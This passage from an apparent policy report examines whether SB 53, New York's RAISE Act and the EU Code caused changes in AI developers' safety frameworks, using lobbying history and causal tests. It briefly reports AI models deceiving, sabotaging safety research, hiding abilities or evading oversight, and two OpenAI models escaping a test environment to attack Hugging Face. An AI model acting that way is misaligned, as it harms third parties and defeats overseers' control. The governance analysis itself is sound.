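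The score would also stay the same if the law had no effect and companies weren't weakening their commitments anyway. The argument needs separate evidence of what would have happened without the law. Zhu found that companies weakened most of the commitments they changed before 2026, which suggests that commitments were already eroding, but companies also weakened most of those they changed afterwards.

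SB 53 has limited power to stop developers from weakening their safety commitments, because it penalises a developer for breaking its framework but not for openly replacing it with an easier one. The law could still discourage developers from doing this by making it embarrassing, which would fit Anthropic's narrower claim about developers quietly abandoning their commitments.

### Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause

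Anthropic's own policy provided an early test. The summary of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, described a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic removed this wording in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, 54 days after SB 53.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund compared the two versions for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The table combines their comparison with the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

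| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied pause if safeguards were inadequate, unless rivals also fell short | Delay only in special cases, such as when Anthropic has a significant lead |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Company commitment for more capable models | Recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds; the lower one required a case that risks were acceptable | One threshold, close to the old higher one; the case is now an industry recommendation |
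| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | In force | Kept |
| Reports on risk | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering overall risk |
| Future safety work | Later safety levels largely undefined | Public roadmap of non-binding goals |

The old promise was weaker than many readers thought. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version onwards, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund say Anthropic still gave the impression that the pause was binding and failed to correct it.

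Anthropic made the change mainly because of a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also found that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. For instance, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove it was high. Finally, one company might be unable to achieve some of the security that the old policy called for.

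Anthropic also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate". It had hoped that governments would be coordinating on safeguards by the time its models became much more capable. The old policy therefore depended partly on expected regulation, and the company reduced its commitments when it came to expect less regulation. This gives some support to the view that the prospect of laws had sustained the pledges. However, Anthropic cited competition at the same time, and that could have produced the same change.

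Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative". They thought dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They became more positive after studying the policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also valued the Risk Reports and the roadmap, although both still depend largely on Anthropic's self-reporting.

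The most important fact for the erosion argument is that the law covered Anthropic's separate compliance framework and not the RSP. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' policies, and argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the law gave legal force to a vague document instead of the detailed RSP. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner than the RSP because it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels.

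SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. It probably would not have done so even if the RSP had been Anthropic's official framework under the law, because Anthropic published the new text and a long explanation on the day the text took effect. That would have met most of the law's requirements for changing a framework. There is also little sign that SB 53 caused the change, since the reasons Anthropic gave would have applied without it.

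Anthropic did drop some smaller promises without announcing it. Zhu found 86 material changes in version 3.0, the 2026 revision. Anthropic's account of the revision ran to more than 14,000 words but didn't mention 27 of the changes (31 percent), even in general terms. One of these was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. In the company's 2024 revision, before the law existed, 15 percent of the changes went unmentioned. Anthropic had published a marked-up copy for several smaller revisions, but not for version 3.0.

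Some of the changes may also have made promises more binding. Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from the RSP to a compliance document. Zhu's method counts such moves as weakenings, but under SB 53 they can give a promise legal force.

The Risk Reports may also be an effect of the rules. Williams and Freund note that the contents of the Risk Reports look broadly consistent with the quarterly reports that SB 53 requires and with the safety reports under the EU Code. A company that has to gather this information for regulators can publish a version of it with less extra work. However, Anthropic presented the Risk Reports as an extension of a document it had produced in May 2025.

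### What happens when a promise becomes enforceable?

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 led to the first prominent dispute over whether a developer had broken its own framework under SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the model was the first OpenAI had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, that rating called for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

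OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the critics had misread it. It said it had meant these safeguards only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability. It had clarified this in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

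Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release in any case. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Before 2026, this dispute would have been about whether OpenAI had kept its word. SB 53 added the possibility of a fine, which made the exact wording of a voluntary document matter much more and gave OpenAI a stronger reason to defend a narrow reading. The dispute does not establish whether the law made OpenAI more or less careful.

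Google faced a similar complaint that month. It had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought a "material" increase in performance, a term that leaves a company more room to argue than a number would. According to Gallagher, Google then released an updated Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later said that it had done additional ones.

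Enforcement can improve conduct and also make promises vaguer. Suppose a specific promise gains a company 3 units of goodwill, and there is a chance p that keeping it will one day mean delaying a model and losing 20 units. Before the law, a company that broke the promise would lose only 5 units, through damage to its reputation, so it would break the promise if that day came. The average loss from making the promise is then 5p, and the company makes it if 5p is less than 3, which means p is below 0.6.

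If the law raises the cost of breaking the promise to 25, the company would keep the promise, at an average cost of 20p, so it makes the promise only if p is below 0.15. In that range, the law makes the company keep a promise it would have broken. If p is between 0.15 and 0.6, the company writes something vaguer instead. Its conduct is no worse than before, because it would have broken the specific promise without the law, but outsiders no longer have a clear standard to hold it to.

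Both effects depend on the law making it worse for a developer to break its promise than to keep it. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Gallagher puts Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour. A fine of that size is unlikely to persuade a large developer to delay a major model, though repeated violations or a public finding of guilt could do the developer far more harm.

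Before SB 53 took effect, Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, including whether to pause development. Enforcement is therefore not the only reason for vague promises.

xAI's promise not to release a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test fits parts of the example. A week after making it in August 2025, according to Gallagher, the company released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. xAI kept the limit in the framework it published for SB 53, which made it enforceable from January 2026, but dropped it that June without giving a reason. The change could reflect the threat of a penalty, or simply a judgement that the test had become a poor measure of honesty.

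## How far did lobbying make the laws copy what companies already did?

Most large developers already had a safety framework when SB 53 took effect, so they could meet its central duty, publishing one, without changing much. Compliance that day would have been high, but the law would have caused little of it. This is reverse causation, because existing practice shaped the law.

Lobbying can lead a law to copy what companies already do, because companies have little reason to fight a duty they already meet and tend to object to duties that would change their behaviour. But legislators may also copy good practice by choice, and the text of the law can look the same in both cases.

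### A law with ten duties

Suppose legislators draft a bill with 14 duties, and company A already meets 8 of them. Lobbyists persuade the legislators to drop 4 of the 6 duties that A doesn't meet. The law then has 10 duties, including the 8 that A already met. If A complies fully on the start date, an inspector will find that it meets all 10, but the law can have caused A to meet at most 2 of them, compared with up to 6 under the original bill.

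Comparing the duties in the law with those that legislators dropped is also misleading. On the day the governor signs, A meets 80 percent of the duties in the law and none of the 4 dropped ones. Companies appear to do what the law requires and ignore the rest, although the law has not yet had any effect.

Company B meets only 3 of the 10 duties. If it complies too, the law may cause 7 changes at B, so a law can change a lagging company a lot even if it changes the leading one very little.

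Earlier bills may also explain why A already met some of the 8 duties. Suppose A adopted 3 of those practices because an earlier bill, which failed, would have required them. The new law still deserves credit for at most 2 changes, but the two bills together deserve credit for at most 5.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated what developers did as well as what they published. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the system down completely. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Operators of computing clusters would have had to check whether customers intended to train a model that large.

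Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, had already amended SB 1047 that August to address concerns from industry, academics and open-source developers, according to Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table follows the main provisions through three stages, using two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection and details from the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

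| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 before the September cuts | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size test, besides 10^26 operations | Training cost over $100 million | Revenue over $100 million | Revenue over $500 million for most duties |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Independent audits | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days |
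| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change the law's scope | A new state board | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

Lobbying is only one explanation for the differences between SB 1047 and its successor. After his veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts, whose June 2025 report emphasised transparency, incident reporting and outside evaluation. Wiener meant his new bill to implement that report. The bill dates from January, but its framework duty may have been added several months later, so a researcher who starts the anticipation window in January may be starting it too early.

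In July the Assembly committee openly copied company practice. It wanted each framework to state the capability levels at which a model might become dangerous. It supported this by quoting documents in which Google and OpenAI had reported how close their models were to the companies' own thresholds, and it called such thresholds "ubiquitous" in the field. The committee also added the $100 million revenue test to spare smaller startups. Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal published nine days before the hearing.

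Other July amendments went further than existing practice. They would have required developers to hire independent auditors each year from 2030, notify the Attorney General the first time a model crossed one of their danger thresholds, and disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled.

Most of this had been cut by the hearing on 11 September. The committee listed the main cuts and said they were meant to address "opposition concerns". The bill no longer required audits or reports of a first threshold crossing. Theft of model weights now counted as an incident only if it led to death or injury. Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risks from internal use, and could send the state confidential summaries instead. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection.

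The removal of the audits is the best evidence that opposition changed the law. The governor's experts had favoured outside assessment, and the committee had added the audits partly for that reason, so neither the veto nor the expert report explains why the audits were removed.

But opponents did not get everything they wanted. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, asked in a joint letter about the September text for at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They objected to the quarterly summaries of internal-use risks. They also opposed exempting developers based on size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The committee had listed the higher revenue threshold among its concessions to opponents, so opponents evidently wanted different things.

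Some changes made the bill stricter. The July version required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the signed text, adds "comply with". "Implement" may already have covered much of this, but the new words make it harder for a developer to argue that its framework is only a statement of intent. Legislators also added the yearly review and required a basic report from frontier developers with little revenue.

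It is hard to establish who asked for each change. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, requested records of Wiener's contacts with industry. Wiener did not respond, and officials in the Legislature declined to release them, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The outlet also found that Anthropic, the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, had spent $200,000 lobbying on it. A company that endorsed the final text may therefore still have sought changes to earlier drafts.

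The bill's description of existing practice also changed. A finding in the July text stated that developers had "already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments, so the legislators were not claiming that frameworks would be new. The complaint about uneven reporting came later. The legislators' stated aim was to make reporting compulsory and consistent, and a researcher should judge the law mainly on that.

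### New York copies California

In June 2025, New York's legislators passed a stricter bill than the one that became law. Gluck made one chart comparing the June bill with SB 53, and a second chart after the governor's amendments.

The biggest loss was a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. With the ban, a court could have judged the developer's decision against a legal standard, but under the amended act it judges the developer largely against the developer's own framework. The amendments also removed a duty to put appropriate safeguards in place, and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

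The amended act kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but defined an incident much more narrowly. The June bill covered theft of model weights, a critical failure of controls, and a model acting without a user's request, provided the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk. The amended act adopted California's definition, under which most of these events count only if someone has died or been injured.

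Gluck's second chart also shows that the amendments added some duties. The final act requires a report with each new model, which the June bill did not, and it lowers the threshold for critical harm from 100 people killed or seriously injured to California's figure of 50. The amendments also removed a provision that held developers responsible only for harms that were a "probable consequence" of their activities, and they created a New York register of large developers. The amended act therefore restricts developers less than the June bill did, but in some respects requires them to disclose more.

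Most of the new wording came from California. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that Governor Hochul's first proposal crossed out the whole act and replaced it with text nearly identical to California's SB 53. City & State (2025) reported that the final deal kept California's law as its base, with a few changes to strengthen it. The San Francisco Public Press compared the provisions that favoured industry and found that about 95 percent of the text matched California's.

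Lobbying was heavy. Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, campaigned against the bill. Another group spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements. Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, said he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists while negotiating, and that the governor's office had insisted on California's approach. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the governor's proposal would remove key provisions the industry opposed.

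But money and letters came from both sides. Assembly member Alex Bores, the other sponsor, co-hosted an event that raised nearly $250,000 for Hochul's re-election, and 73 of the 79 letters to legislators supported the bill. In her approval message, Hochul justified the changes by saying that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*).

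The governor's proposal also moved the RAISE Act closer to California's law than the local industry had asked. Tech:NYC, New York's technology lobbying group, had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's, according to sources quoted in Transformer's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. After she signed the act, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced the patchwork of state rules.

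New York probably copied SB 53 because lobbying there created pressure for a weaker bill and SB 53 was a convenient text to use. If so, concessions that companies won in California became part of New York's law without being renegotiated. The narrow definition of an incident is an example. Gounardes's office said he had worded the provision on stolen weights to close a loophole in California's version, but the copied text reopened it.

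### How the Code kept outside evaluation

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. It does not explain in detail how to meet these duties, so the people drafting the Code had to. They could draw on company documents, because seven developers published their first frameworks between the Code's first draft in November 2024 and its final text in July 2025. Those developers could also read the drafts, so the drafters and developers may have copied each other.

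Independent testing was among the most disputed subjects. According to CSIS, industry argued that requiring it went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text kept the requirement but narrowed it, with exceptions for models similar to safe ones and for developers that cannot find qualified experts.

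Supporters of outside scrutiny did better with the Code than in California, where the audits were dropped. But the two measures are not equivalent, because the Code's evaluators test models, while California's auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its own protocol.

CSIS describes a "coevolution" of the American laws and the Code, in which the same companies, academics and campaigners advised several governments at once. It doubts that the resemblance between them came from Europe exporting its rules. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report that SB 53 was meant to implement.

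CSIS also cites researchers at Oxford who found a great deal of agreement between the Code and companies' published frameworks. That agreement can't show who influenced whom. Drafters may have based the Code on company frameworks, companies may have consulted the draft Code when writing their frameworks, or the two groups may have shared advisers.

### What the companies asked for

In a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to treat developers as compliant with state law if they had signed the Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency (Lehane 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the Code, and it already had an agreement with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

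Under the proposal, OpenAI would have satisfied SB 53 through commitments it had already made elsewhere, so it would have been almost impossible to credit the law with any change at the company. SB 53 instead allows the Office of Emergency Services to recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict, but not the European Code.

In a letter to legislators supporting the bill, Anthropic said the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar approaches. Anthropic thus came close to admitting that the law would change little at the company, though it also argued that the law would stop competitors from cutting back.

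Anthropic may have wanted to raise its rivals' costs by making its own practices the legal standard. But a company that believed in its safety policy would also want others to follow it, so we can't tell from the letter which motive mattered more.

Meta's position is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, reports that Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. It lists no public stance for Meta on California's SB 53, but the last of these groups also opposed that bill unless legislators amended it. Under the method the institute used for the RAISE Act, that would count as opposition by Meta. A trade group's letter is weak evidence of any one member's position, though, because members often disagree.

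The institute reports that Meta lobbied in Europe in 2022 and 2023 against strict duties for general-purpose models and sought exemptions for open-source systems. OpenAI lobbied in 2023 to weaken parts of the AI Act. But CSIS notes that representatives of EU member states were themselves reluctant to regulate the most advanced models.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to improve security throughout development. The company had lobbied against the law the year before, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A month before the request, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

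Most of SB 53's definition of an incident would not cover such an attack unless it caused death, injury or enormous losses. New York's June 2025 bill might have covered it, because it included models acting on their own. OpenAI asked for monitoring rather than the wider reporting duty, but its request concerned the kind of early warning that both legislatures had removed.

The request could lead to another case of reverse causation. OpenAI said its stronger safeguards had already required "substantial engineering work" and delayed its research. If California required similar safeguards, OpenAI would comply on the first day through measures it had adopted after its own accident. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the added costs could form a "moat" against smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary.

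### Empty laws or a floor for everyone?

One reading of this history is that lobbying left the laws with no effect. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched industry practice passed. Most of the duties that legislators cut would have required new behaviour, such as audits, reports of stolen weights and published assessments of internal use. They kept the duty to publish a framework, which the leading companies already met.

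The laws can also be read as turning good practice into a minimum for every large developer. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes much of SB 53 as codifying what major companies already claimed to do, which it says levels the playing field. On this view, the laws' effect on developers that didn't already follow these practices matters more than their effect on those that did.

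Some companies are like B. CSIS cites a 2025 index in which only three of seven AI companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. But SB 53 may not cover all seven, and it sets no standard for the tests. The Assembly committee noted that developers need only explain whether and how they assess, reduce and manage catastrophic risks. A company could therefore meet the law's disclosure requirements and still be well behind others on safety.

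SB 53 may also cover few developers. In May 2026, public estimates put only three models above its threshold, according to CSIS: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Both companies had frameworks before the law. The count is probably too low, since Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 though none of its models is on the list, but it suggests that few large developers lacked a framework before the law.

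The table sets out which of SB 53's duties were new, and to whom.

| Duty | Before the law | New to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Twelve developers had done so by February 2025 | Any large developer outside the twelve |
| Summarise risk assessments with each model | Common, but detail varied widely | Developers whose model cards left them out |
| Justify material changes | Several companies explained their revisions | xAI, which never had |
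| Follow the framework or risk a state fine | Breaking a promise mainly harmed a company's reputation | Every large developer |
| Report incidents to the state | The state had no dedicated system | Every frontier developer |
| Send summaries of internal-use risks | The state had no dedicated system | Every large developer |
| Give anonymous whistleblowers monthly updates | Some companies had reporting channels | Unclear |

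The duty to justify changes should be one of the easier ones to test, because the result is public. xAI kept to its old habit in its June 2026 rewrite, so the law had no visible effect on the company where an outsider could most easily have seen one.

Many companies might set up an anonymous channel without a law, but few would choose on their own to send monthly updates to the person who complained. If companies' policies began to include these updates in late 2025, SB 53 would be the most likely cause. Checking this would require the policies to be public, but many are internal.

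Illinois may eventually provide a better test than California. It kept the independent audit requirement that California dropped, so the industry did not prevail in both states. Since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined scored zero on internal audit, many developers will probably have to adopt new practices before the requirement takes effect in 2028.

Much of what SB 53 added is confidential for now, including the incident reports and the summaries of internal-use risks. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. If the first report lists no incidents, developers may have been careful, they may have failed to report incidents, or the September amendments may have left very little to report.

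## When several rules ask for the same thing, how can one tell which caused a change?

New York's amended RAISE Act reuses most of SB 53's text, and the Code addresses many of the same topics in different words. A developer that starts reviewing its safety framework every year may therefore be responding to any of the three. If two or more of them would each have been enough to produce the change, the change is overdetermined. The usual test for a cause is to ask whether the change would have happened without it. That test fails here because, with any one rule removed, another would still have produced the change.

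Suppose the Code and SB 53 would each have led a company to start a yearly review. If either rule had not existed, the company would still have started the review because of the other. A test that credits a rule only when the change would not have happened without it therefore credits neither, although the company would have had no yearly review if neither rule had existed.

Lawyers call this the "but-for" test and have long known about the flaw. In their standard example, two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have destroyed alone. Each person who lit a fire can truthfully say the house would have burned anyway.

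### Wright's test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a better test in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). A condition counts as a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. One fire, a flammable house and the absence of firefighters are together enough to burn the house down. The flammable house and the absence of firefighters are not enough without the fire, so the fire is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the other fire.

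One sufficient set for the yearly review consists of SB 53's duty, a company the law covers and the company's willingness to obey. Another has the Code in place of SB 53, so both rules count as causes.

Wright's test also works when no rule is enough alone. Imagine a company that will build an incident-reporting system only if at least two jurisdictions want one, and the EU, California and New York all do. Removing any one of them leaves two, so the but-for test clears all three. Under Wright's test, the EU and California form a sufficient pair in which each is necessary. The same is true of the other pairs, so all three rules are causes. (The earlier example of two pending bills had the opposite problem, because the company needed both and the but-for test credited each with the whole change.)

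Timing can rule out a cause. If one fire destroys the house an hour before the other arrives, the later fire did not burn it down. Similarly, if a company adopted a yearly review for the Code in August 2025, SB 53 did not start that review when it took effect in January 2026. It could at most have helped to keep the review going.

Anticipatory compliance makes this order hard to establish. The company might have adopted the review in August because it expected the California law, and a reader could not tell this from the two start dates.

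### Dividing the credit

Wright's test shows only whether a rule contributed to a change, but a researcher may also want to know how much it contributed. Suppose a developer would adopt no safety measures with neither rule, 8 under the Code alone, 6 under SB 53 alone, and 10 under both.

Removing the Code would eliminate 4 measures and removing SB 53 would eliminate 2, so the but-for test accounts for only 6 of the 10. Crediting each rule with everything it would have achieved alone gives 14. Both totals are off by 4 because either rule alone would have produced 4 of the measures, which the but-for test leaves out and the second method counts twice.

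The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains from cooperation, divides credit among the causes so that their shares add up to the total effect. Each cause's share is the average amount it adds when it arrives, taken over every order in which the causes could arrive.

| Order of arrival | Added by the Code | Added by SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The Code, then SB 53 | 8 | 2 |
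| SB 53, then the Code | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

In this example, the calculation amounts to crediting each rule with the measures that only it would have produced (4 for the Code and 2 for SB 53) and splitting the other 4 evenly between them.

The even split is a convention, and its result depends on how many causes the researcher lists. Suppose New York's and Illinois's laws would each have produced the same 6 measures as California's. If all four rules count separately, each gets a quarter of the credit for the 4 shared measures. The Code's credit falls from 6 to 5, and the three states' combined credit rises from 4 to 5, only because two legislatures copied another's law. Treating laws with copied text as one cause makes more sense, unless the question is about a particular state.

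Voluntary practice raises a similar problem. If the developer would have adopted 3 of the 4 shared measures without either rule, perhaps because of the Seoul pledge, those 3 should be subtracted before any split. That leaves 4.5 measures for the Code and 2.5 for SB 53.

In practice, a researcher sees only the 10 measures that the developer adopted, not the 8 or the 6, and has to work out from other evidence which measures each rule would have produced.

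### Words that only one rule uses

Vocabulary is one source of evidence, because the two rules often describe similar duties in different terms. The table compares California's SB 53, as enacted, with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most advanced models.

| Subject | SB 53 | The Code | Company wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of risk | "Catastrophic risk" | "Systemic risk" | xAI added SB 53's term in December 2025 and used the Code's in June 2026 |
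| Levels of danger | "Thresholds" | "Systemic risk tiers" | Anthropic and xAI refer to "risk tiers" |
| Incidents | "Critical safety incident" | "Serious incident" | Microsoft changed "serious incidents" to "serious or critical incidents" |
| Framework updates | Published with a justification within 30 days | Dated, numbered changelog; sent to the AI Office within five business days | Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days |
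| Outside testers | "Third-party evaluators" | "Independent external evaluators" | Microsoft now discloses "the extent to which" third parties take part, a phrase from SB 53 |

New York and Illinois share most of California's terms, so a match with SB 53 may not distinguish it from the other state laws.

xAI's documents show how informative such matches can be. In August 2025, xAI (2025) introduced its framework as covering "significant risks". When xAI retitled the document a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework" in December, it also inserted "including catastrophic risks" into almost the same sentence.

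Other passages in the December version follow SB 53. The law's list of topics begins with national standards, international standards and industry best practices, and xAI named an example of each in that order. The law also covers extensive internal use and models that get around oversight, and xAI wrote that it reviews risks "like oversight evasion" before an "extensive rollout" inside the company.

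xAI's title alone would have been weak evidence of a link to SB 53. Zhu's list of documents shows that Meta had called its policy a "Frontier AI Framework" in February 2025, when SB 53 was a month old. In July, the bill still required a "protocol". Lawmakers may have taken the word "framework" from the industry, and xAI could have taken its title from Meta. The link is convincing because xAI named the law and copied its definition of catastrophic risk.

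xAI's June 2026 rewrite matches the Code much more closely. The Code requires signatories to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" to each risk they identify, with a safety margin, and to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. xAI used nearly the same sentence, but changed "safety margin" to "margin of security". Both texts then make acceptable risk a condition for "the making available on the market, and/or the use of the model". xAI is very unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently.

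xAI also listed the Code's five steps for analysing a risk in the Code's order. Under model testing, it gave the same eight examples, from question-and-answer sets to proxy evaluations for classified material.

The differences between the texts matter too. The Code says that if a risk is unacceptable, signatories "will" take certain steps, including withdrawing or recalling the model where necessary. xAI wrote that it "may" take steps from its own list, which leaves out withdrawal and recall. It also kept only four of the Code's eleven examples of how to monitor a model after release and dropped the rest, including bug bounties.

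The Code calls for "measurable" risk tiers. xAI's December framework had two measurable limits, one on dishonest answers in the MASK test and one requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. The June version has neither, and it refers to risk tiers without defining any. xAI may have defined them in a fuller version for the AI Office. But nothing in the Code called for deleting the public limits, so the Code explains the new wording much better than the deletions.

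### Does harmful manipulation reveal the Code's influence?

Harmful manipulation is a useful clue because the Code covers it and the state laws do not. Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September 2025, Microsoft in February 2026, Anthropic in March and xAI in June. Google and the other three companies had signed the Code's safety chapter by then.

The evidence is strongest for xAI, which stated in a footnote to its definition of "Harmful Manipulation Risks" that the term came from the Code. Microsoft linked its update to the Code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act together, but only the Code could explain why it added harmful manipulation. Microsoft added loss of control at the same time, but all three rules cover that risk, so this addition cannot be credited to any one of them.

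Anthropic's case depends more on inference. The Frontier Compliance Framework it published for SB 53 in December 2025 did not list manipulation as a risk. Anthropic introduced "nascent risk tiers for Harmful Manipulation" ten weeks later, according to the change log that Zhu reproduces. The entry uses the Code's term "systemic risk categories", but gives Anthropic's changing view of threats as the reason for revising its tiers.

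Anthropic and xAI each wrote a document with SB 53 in mind, left manipulation out, and added it later. SB 53 was evidently not enough to make either company include it, and neither was the Code by December, although its duties had applied since August. The delay would make sense if the companies were preparing for enforcement in August 2026. They may also have covered manipulation earlier, in the confidential frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office.

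Of the four cases for crediting a rule, DeepMind's is the weakest. 51 days after the EU's duties began, DeepMind added a danger threshold for manipulation, which it calls a "critical capability level". It said the addition built on its own research into how generative AI can manipulate people. That is believable, because companies have tracked similar risks without a law. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, included persuasion almost a year before the first draft of the Code.

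### Which law shaped Anthropic's compliance framework?

Anthropic said its compliance framework was for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", so we can expect the framework to draw on a mixture of sources. The table matches each of the framework's main parts with the closest source.

| Part of the framework | Closest source |
|---|---|
| Publication before 1 January 2026 | SB 53 |
| Justifying material changes within 30 days | SB 53 |
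| Changelog with version numbers and dates | The Code |
| Harmful manipulation | The Code |
| Protection of model weights, incident response | Both |
| Threshold for AI that automates AI research | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |

Zhu is right that the changelog goes beyond California's SB 53, which requires only a justification, but the Code already requires signatories to include a changelog saying how and why they have updated their framework. Anthropic seems to have combined the two duties in one section.

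The last row shows a voluntary policy shaping a legal document. On 8 July 2026 Anthropic published version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Sixteen days later, it changed the compliance framework's threshold for automated research, and said in the change log that it had done so to match the RSP. A June revision had also aligned some terminology with the RSP. SB 53 requires a large developer to define thresholds but lets it choose them, so the law can explain why Anthropic published a threshold but not why it chose that one.

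### Microsoft's review interval

Microsoft originally promised to review its framework every six months. It later weakened this to yearly reviews, a change it said was made "to align with regulatory obligations."

Microsoft did not say which obligation it meant. SB 53 requires a review at least once a year. The Code requires an assessment every twelve months after a model's release, or sooner if the company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate. Either rule could have led to the new interval, so the interval would have been the same with only one of them in place.

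Neither rule required Microsoft to change anything, because reviewing its framework every six months already met the yearly minimum. The rules could still have caused the change by giving Microsoft a lower standard to adopt. SB 53's penalties also gave it a reason to do so, because promising reviews twice as often as the law requires adds legal risk without any legal benefit.

Wright's test can handle this case. A yearly legal minimum and a company that wants to promise no more than the minimum are together enough to produce the change, and the minimum is a necessary part of that set. The company's preference is also necessary, because a rival with the same legal duties but a different attitude would have kept the six-month interval.

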